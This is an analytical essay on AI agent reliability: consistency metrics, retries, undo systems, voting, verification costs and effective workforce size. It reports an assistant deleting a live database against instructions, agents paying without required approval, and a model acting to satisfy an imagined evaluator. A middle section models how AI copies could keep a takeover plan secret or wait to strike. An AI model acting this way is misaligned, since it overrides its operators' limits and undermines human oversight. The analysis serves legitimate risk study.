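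On the other 25 tasks, which had no simulated employee, Sol succeeded in 55% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 80% of these tasks and every time on 32%. If every task had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been 99.8% and 0.8%. Differences in difficulty lower coverage, but they raise pass^k because a model can be dependable on the easy tasks even if its average is poor.

An employer could give Sol only the tasks it has always got right, but eight successes in a row are weak evidence that it is dependable. A model with a true success rate of 69% would get eight in a row about 5% of the time. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a perfect record makes the usual estimate of uncertainty zero, but it does not show that the model never fails.

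Other tests show that a single success rate can hide how inconsistent an agent is. In one part of *AM-Bench* (2026), which gives agents incomplete or ambiguous instructions, an OpenAI model and GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, each succeeded at least once in three runs on 49.0% of tasks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in all three runs on 31.3% of tasks, and the OpenAI model did so on 25.5%. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents never succeeded three times in a row on any task of one type.

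Companies often report only the success rate for one attempt. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a banking test from March, the best score was 25.5% for one attempt and 13.4% when all four attempts had to succeed. By December, the top score in Artificial Analysis' own run of the test, the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, was 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max. Artificial Analysis gives no figure for repeated success, so it is unclear whether consistency has also doubled.

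Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model tried every task five times on 26 τ-bench tasks and on GAIA, a test of general assistance. Accuracy rose a lot over the period, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Results varied between runs even for the models whose random word choice the researchers could switch off.

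Their measure of consistency is the average of (2p − 1)^2 over tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, so an agent can score high by failing regularly. In March 2026, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an early version of the group's results, showed a consistency of 0.77 for an agent that was right 83% of the time and 0.69 for one that was right 32% of the time.

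### How numbers raise the risk

Most failures in these tests do no lasting harm, but some kinds of failure would in real use. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They report safety separately from their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

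Running more copies makes an irreversible mistake more likely. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of making one, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies does so is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Copies | Chance of at least one lasting mistake |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The coverage formula also gives the chance that at least one copy makes a lasting mistake, if each copy's chance of success is replaced by its chance of such a mistake. To keep the total risk for 1,000 copies below 1%, each copy's risk would have to be below one in 100,000. Testing for that would take about 300,000 trials without a lasting mistake. If a million copies each worked for 1,000 hours, they would still cause one catastrophe on average at the American aviation regulator's target rate of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

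Copies of the same model often make the same mistakes, so many can fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of making a mistake. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one. If all the copies face the same situation and either all get it right or all get it wrong, that chance falls to 0.1%, but any failure means 1,000 mistakes at once. The average number of mistakes is one in both cases, but an insurer could plan more easily for one mistake in most years than for 1,000 on the same day.

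### Rehearsing, undoing and voting first

A developer can have copies test their plans in a simulation, where failure is harmless, and carry out only the best plan in the real world. The simulator then acts as a verifier, so the precision ceiling applies. If a plan depends on ten features of the world and the simulator has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, all ten are right only about 60% of the time, however many rehearsals the copies run.

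Agents may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. In an early run of Bank-World, Gemini refunded a customer $204 in two payments instead of one because it reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". This was harmless, but a rehearsal is less informative if the agent is trying to satisfy an evaluator it imagines. Rupawalla changed some of the details that gave the test away.

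Undoing a mistake makes retrying possible again. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, which saves a computer system's state before each batch of an agent's actions and undoes the batch if it makes things worse. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent and its working environment to an earlier point but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, so the next attempt can avoid the same mistake.

Such systems work best inside an environment the developer controls. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a developer can always restore an agent's context by deleting the later text, but can restore the outside world only partly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that the ability to undo was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

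Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone has a full record of the earlier state.
- The agent can restore that state without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

Researchers sorted 536 tools that agents use to work with other software into five classes by how far the tools' effects can be reversed. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, 115 fell in the least reversible one. These labels are drafts made with AI help. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, and agreed with only 75. In most of the other cases, the reviewer judged the effects harder to undo.

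Restoring a backup can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else add to it, and then restored the original, which erased the other person's work. A more careful method kept both changes when they were in separate paragraphs and stopped for help when they overlapped. Undoing a mistake also requires someone to notice it in time, which is hard when there is no easy way to check the work.

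Copies can also vote before any of them acts. If each copy independently proposes a harmful action 1% of the time, all three copies will propose one only once in a million times. But requiring all three to agree also blocks some good actions. If each copy proposes the right action 90% of the time, all three do so only 73% of the time. This is worthwhile when waiting is harmless, as it usually is for a payment.

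Bank-World shows how shared mistakes weaken this protection. On one task, agents had to credit a customer for returned payments and charge a processing fee. In 27 of 32 attempts across four models, the agent took the fee out of the credit and then charged it again. Each model made this mistake in at least five of its eight attempts, so a vote among copies of any one model would probably have approved the double charge.

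A mixed panel would have done better on another task, dividing $40,000 among three partners. Gemini and Grok got this wrong in 15 of 16 attempts, with the same wrong payments each time, while Opus and Sol were right every time. The disagreement would have been a reason to stop and ask a person.

Approval by a person helps only if the software enforces it. On nine Bank-World tasks that required approval, agents went ahead without it or paid a different amount in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they acted. Frequent approval requests also take up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to records of an older model's ordinary work and found that the rules would have required a person's approval about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, people would have to make nearly 16,000 decisions a day for 1,000 copies doing ten runs each.

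### Could unreliable copies overpower humanity?

Karnofsky's claim that hundreds of millions of roughly human-level copies could overpower humanity depends partly on how much of the effort the copies could retry after a failure. They could retry research. In Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra tells a story in which a company deploys many copies of one model to automate science and technology, and the AI takeover comes later. A failed experiment before the takeover would waste time and money but alarm nobody. The same is true of most failed attempts to earn money.

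An open attempt to seize power is different, because if it failed, people would learn what the copies intended. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, focuses on the first time AIs could disempower humanity if they tried. That ability might belong to one agent acting alone, a coordinated group, or several agents that happen to seek power at about the same time.

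Karnofsky's argument is about a coordinated group, which can become easier to expose as it grows. If 1,000 copies must keep a plan secret and each has an independent 0.1% chance of giving it away, the secret survives only 37% of the time. For 300 million copies to have at least a 50% chance of keeping it, each copy's risk would have to be below about one in 430 million. A smaller group would be less likely to be discovered, but it would lose the large numbers the argument relies on.

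Some writers also expect the earliest attempts to come from the most overconfident AIs. Suppose that success takes ten years of preparation and that 1,000 AIs independently estimate this time, with an average of ten years and a standard deviation of two. The lowest estimate will typically be about three and a half years. An AI that acted on it would probably fail and warn everyone else. On this view, unreliability weakens the takeover claim considerably.

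The opposing view is that enough of the work can be retried. Copies might spend years doing useful research and gaining resources, and reach the one step that allowed no retry only when they were so far ahead that it was very likely to succeed. An AI that judged its own chances well would wait until then. Copies of one model would also tend to make similar estimates and keep or break a secret together, so calculations that assume independence predict the first slip too early.

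*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* distinguishes a coordinated failure, in which every copy turns against people at once, from one person's copy going wrong somewhere, which it describes as almost guaranteed unless things change. More copies make the second kind of failure more likely, and its danger depends on how much harm one copy could do before people or other AIs stopped it.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a failure. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds and r the chance that a failure provokes a response that prevents any further attempts. If q and r are the same for every attempt, the chance of eventual success is q/(q + r(1 − q)). The table uses q = 10%.

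| Chance that a failure ends all further attempts (r) | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 92% |

If people always respond decisively to a failed attempt, the copies get only one chance, however many there are. If people rarely respond, the copies can keep trying, so even a low success rate is enough. The formula leaves out partial responses and what either side learns from a failure.

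A response may not be reliable. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says that people might never establish that an AI had caused a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that there may be warnings but that people must prepare in advance to make use of them. It compares AI with the Apollo 1 fire, after which NASA's engineers could work out what had gone wrong because they already understood the rocket well.

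People may also have only one chance. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares building a superintelligent AI to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repair. They can sometimes send it new software, but that can't fix every error. Similarly, if developers discovered a flaw in an AI's aims only after it had become more powerful than they were, they might be unable to correct it.

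## How many copies does reliability use up?

Retrying, voting and checking all use copies to gain reliability, so a developer's effective workforce is smaller than the number of copies it can run. Suppose a developer can run a million copies, and each attempt at a task occupies one copy for a day. If every attempt were right and needed no check, the copies would finish a million tasks a day. If retries, votes and checks raise the average to 2.5 days of copy time per finished task, the copies finish 400,000 tasks a day, so the effective workforce is 400,000 flawless copies.

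### Turning copies into effective workers

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, retrying until a perfect check accepts the result takes 1/p attempts on average. If each check takes c times as much computing as an attempt, finishing a task takes an average of (1 + c)/p attempts' worth of computing. Zhao and colleagues prove this formula for each step of a long task.

If a check takes as much work as an attempt, copies that are right 90% of the time use the work of about 2.2 attempts per task, so a million copies amount to 450,000 effective workers. Most of the loss comes from checking, since only one attempt in ten fails. Copies that are right 5% of the time use the work of 40 attempts per task, which leaves 25,000 effective workers.

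Voting until one answer leads by three takes about 3.7 attempts at p = 0.9, by the formula in the section on long tasks. That leaves 270,000 effective workers, fewer than with the perfect check. Voting would leave more only if checking one answer took more work than about 2.4 attempts.

The table shows how many effective workers remain out of a million if the developer wants at least 99% of the finished work to be right. The fallible checks accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, like the neighbour in the cottage example.

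| Method | p = 0.9 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check that costs nothing | 900,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Perfect check that costs one attempt | 450,000 | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| Perfect check that costs ten attempts | 82,000 | 27,000 | 4,500 |
| Vote with a lead of three | 270,000 | none | none |
| Several independent fallible checks | 260,000 | 85,000 | 15,000 |
| One fallible check | none | none | none |

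Voting fails in the last two columns because the table assumes that all wrong copies give the same answer. The last row is empty because of the precision ceiling, which is 98.8% at p = 0.9 and lower for weaker copies. Panels of AI judges fall between the last two rows because their mistakes overlap.

A poor check can also make the workforce look bigger than it is. At p = 0.05, copies with one fallible check finish 70,000 tasks a day, almost three times as many as copies with a perfect check that takes the same amount of work, but 47,500 of those results are wrong.

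### How the assumptions change the count

A check took roughly as much work as an attempt in the one case where Zhao and colleagues measured it. GPT-6 Astra used 87% as many tokens to give a yes-or-no verdict on a step of a long calculation as it used to do the step. Software tests often take far less work than writing the code, and a person's review can take far more.

The table's figures are also calculated as if every task were equally hard. Suppose copies are right 95% of the time on half of the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half. With a perfect check that takes as much computing as one attempt, a 50% success rate on every task would leave 250,000 effective workers. This mix has the same average but leaves only about 48,000, because the hard half takes up 95% of the computing. If the developer gives up on the hard tasks, the effective workforce rises to 475,000, but it can do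 only half of the work.

The number of copies used up also depends on where the checks go in a long task. Astra got about 5% of the steps wrong in Zhao and colleagues' 16-step calculations. By their formula for perfect checks, a million copies would do the work of about 510,000 error-free ones if they checked every step, 670,000 if they checked every four steps and 420,000 if they checked only at the end. In the test, checking every four steps took slightly more work than the formula predicts, which lowers the 670,000 to about 630,000.

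Attempts also vary in how many tokens they use. On the chains of 16 mathematics problems, copies that reread the full history at every step used about 35,000 input tokens per chain. Copies that received only the earlier answers they needed used about 3,200, including the text for their checks.

These figures count copies, and each copy may do more work than a person. If copies work at ten times human speed, the low end of Amodei's range, 25,000 effective workers do the work of 250,000 people. The starting number may also be much larger than a million. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the computing capacity now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Dividing Karnofsky's several hundred million copies by 40 still leaves several million. But dividing by 40 only makes sense for tasks that the copies sometimes get right, and where there is a way to tell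 when they have.

### Many weak attempts or one strong one

A developer can spend the same money on many attempts by a cheap model or a few by an expensive one. Brown and colleagues compared the two options in 2024 on the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite, using the prices of the time.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
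| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

DeepSeek solved more issues than GPT-4o for less than a third of the money. But the table counts an issue as solved if any of the five attempts was right, and it leaves out the cost of the tests that would pick the right one. Running tests on all 1,500 DeepSeek attempts would cancel the saving if each run cost more than about two cents. Without tests, the developer would have to choose an attempt at random and would solve only 15.9% of the issues, fewer than GPT-4o.

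Expensive checks generally favour strong models, because a check costs about the same whichever model did the work. Suppose a weak model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, while a strong one costs $10 and succeeds 90% of the time. If checks are free, each success costs about $3.30 with the weak model and $11 with the strong one. Once a check costs more than $3.50, the strong model is cheaper, because it needs a third as many checks per success.

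Even when checking answers takes little computing, the best choice of model varies from task to task. Brown and colleagues gave two Llama-3 models, one about nine times the size of the other, the same amount of computing. The small model always had higher coverage on two sets of mathematics questions and one of formal proofs, while the large one almost always did better on programming competition problems.

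The model with the lowest price per token isn't always the cheapest for the whole job. Among the proprietary models that Meyerson and colleagues considered for their million-step puzzle, gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected total cost. The open model gpt-oss-20B had an even lower projected cost, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

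These comparisons go out of date quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that on the AIME mathematics competition, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the test did about as well as a $1.00 model had three months earlier. A developer might therefore wait a few months instead of buying many attempts from a weak model. But at any given time, some tasks are beyond every cheap model, such as the four FrontierMath problems that only GPT-5.2 Pro had solved.

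### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

With a fixed budget, every check a developer pays for leaves less money for attempts. Iyengar's SPLIT method finds a good division through a trial on tasks with known answers:

1. Models make a number of attempts at each trial task, usually 32, and the verifier judges them.
2. SPLIT estimates how much success rates vary between tasks, how often different models fail on the same tasks and how often the verifier is wrong.
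3. It predicts the success rate for every combination of models, attempts and checks that the budget allows, and picks the best.

Iyengar compared SPLIT's choices with the best ones in hindsight on tasks that were not in the trial. SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in every setting, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

| Fixed rule | Test | Points lost | Points lost by SPLIT |
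|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model with the best accuracy for its price | MATH | 19.8 | 0.5 |
| Use the strongest model | MATH | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Have judges check each attempt nine times | GPQA | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| Have a judge check each attempt once | GPQA | 2.6 | 0.02 |
| Accept any fix that the verifier rates above 50% | SWE-bench Verified | 2.6 | 0.3 |

The strongest-model rule lost so much on MATH because of small budgets. One attempt by the large Llama model used about eight units, so with a budget of four the rule made no attempts and scored zero. With the same budget, SPLIT made three attempts with the small model and solved 36% of the problems. On SWE-bench Verified, where checking a lone attempt lowered the success rate, SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

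Another rule in the comparison, adapted from work by Singhi and colleagues, raises the number of attempts by about 48% and the number of checks per attempt by about 31% each time the budget doubles. It lost 0.05 points on MATH-500, slightly better than SPLIT, but 1.2 points on GPQA and 12 on MATH.

SPLIT often predicted the success rate poorly. On MATH, the largest error across the options averaged 11 points, but its choices were only half a point from the best. Most of the error applied equally to all the options, so it didn't change their order.

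The headline range makes SPLIT look somewhat better than it should, because it uses the best version for each setting. A simpler version that assumed the verifier was equally accurate on every task lost 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, almost as much as the fixed pass mark did. The MATH results also used a simulated verifier. On MATH, the trial took about 2,000 attempts with known answers for each model, which is easy when an answer key exists but expensive when an expert has to judge every attempt.

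On programming problems, stopping at the first accepted attempt matched the success rate of SPLIT's fixed plan with 5 to 25% less of the budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

### The falling price of a finished task

If attempts get cheaper, the same budget can support more retries. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the price of reaching a given test score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price on the market, so models that write long solutions didn't look artificially cheap. These are the trends for models that offered the best value when they appeared:

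| Test | Price falls each year by a factor of | 90% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 |

The software estimate is based on 13 data points, and its margin of error includes a price rise. This is unfortunate because software issues are the closest of the three to paid work.

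*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds much slower change. Using a market-wide price index adjusted for model quality, Zhu estimates that the price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. His estimates for the price of a completed task range from a 44% annual fall to a 120% annual rise, and none is statistically distinguishable from no change. The November version withdrew a per-task result from the first version, from August.

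These results conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues follow the best-value models, whereas Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, including poor-value ones. Zhu also had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all the earlier months. He compares his result with an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. He says he can't test this estimate because his data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the trend behind it. The estimates that show costs falling faster are more relevant here because a developer who is free to switch models can use the cheapest one that performs well enough.

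Even so, only part of a tenfold fall in price lets the same chips run more copies. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about three a year to better methods, which let a model reach the same score with less computing. Cheaper chips and smaller profit margins also lower the price, but they don't increase the number of copies that a fixed stock of chips can run.

Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models are larger and write much more before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this cost will remain a burden because harder tasks take more steps and the developer pays for each one. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks cost more but argues that the cost of reaching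 any given level of ability falls fast.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes rising costs to longer tasks. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved.

Falling prices may do little for tasks far beyond a model's horizon. If fatal errors occur at a constant rate, each extra horizon's length of work halves the success rate and doubles the number of attempts needed. If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would and checks are free, retrying costs as much as a person once the task is about five times the horizon. Making attempts ten times cheaper raises that limit only to about eight times. But on the METR-style curve from the first section, the success rate falls much more slowly, and retrying would stay cheaper than a person up to about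 32 times the horizon. METR has too few long tasks to show which curve is right at those lengths.

### When people do the checking

When work is hard to check, the scarce resource is often people's time. Suppose 1,000 reviewers work eight hours a day and spend 15 minutes on each attempt. They can judge 32,000 attempts a day, and they accept 28,800 results if copies are right 90% of the time, or 1,600 if copies are right 5% of the time. If a developer runs a million copies that each make one attempt a day, the other 968,000 add nothing, because nobody has time to read their work. Reviewing all million attempts would take more than 31,000 people.

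Spare copies can still help by screening the work first. If an AI verifier with the neighbour's error rates filtered the attempts at p = 0.05, about 32% of the work that reached reviewers would be right, and reviewers would accept about 10,000 results a day instead of 1,600. This would occupy about 460,000 copies. Real filters may help less. The verifier in Google DeepMind's Erdős project passed about 15 gradable answers for every one that solved the intended problem. Wrong answers that get through a filter also tend to be plausible, so they probably take longer to judge.

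Review time also determines whether using AI saves any labour. If reviewing an attempt takes r hours and doing the task takes a person h hours, retrying until an attempt succeeds takes r/p hours of review on average. The person saves time only if p is greater than r/h. The condition is the same if they review a single attempt and do the task themselves when it fails. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so reviewing each attempt at a six-hour task has to take less than about two hours. Any help the person gives during an attempt counts towards that limit, and people intervened in more than half of the tasks of this length that the agents completed.

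Cheaper computing does little to reduce this cost. Suppose an attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge for the whole task, a human review costs 10%, and half of the attempts succeed. Each accepted result then costs an average of 26% of the human price, including 20 points for review. If attempts became ten times cheaper, the total would fall only to about 21%. If reviews took half as long, it would fall to 16%. If a model cost a tenth as much but succeeded half as often, the total would rise to 41%, because people would have to review twice as many attempts for each accepted result.
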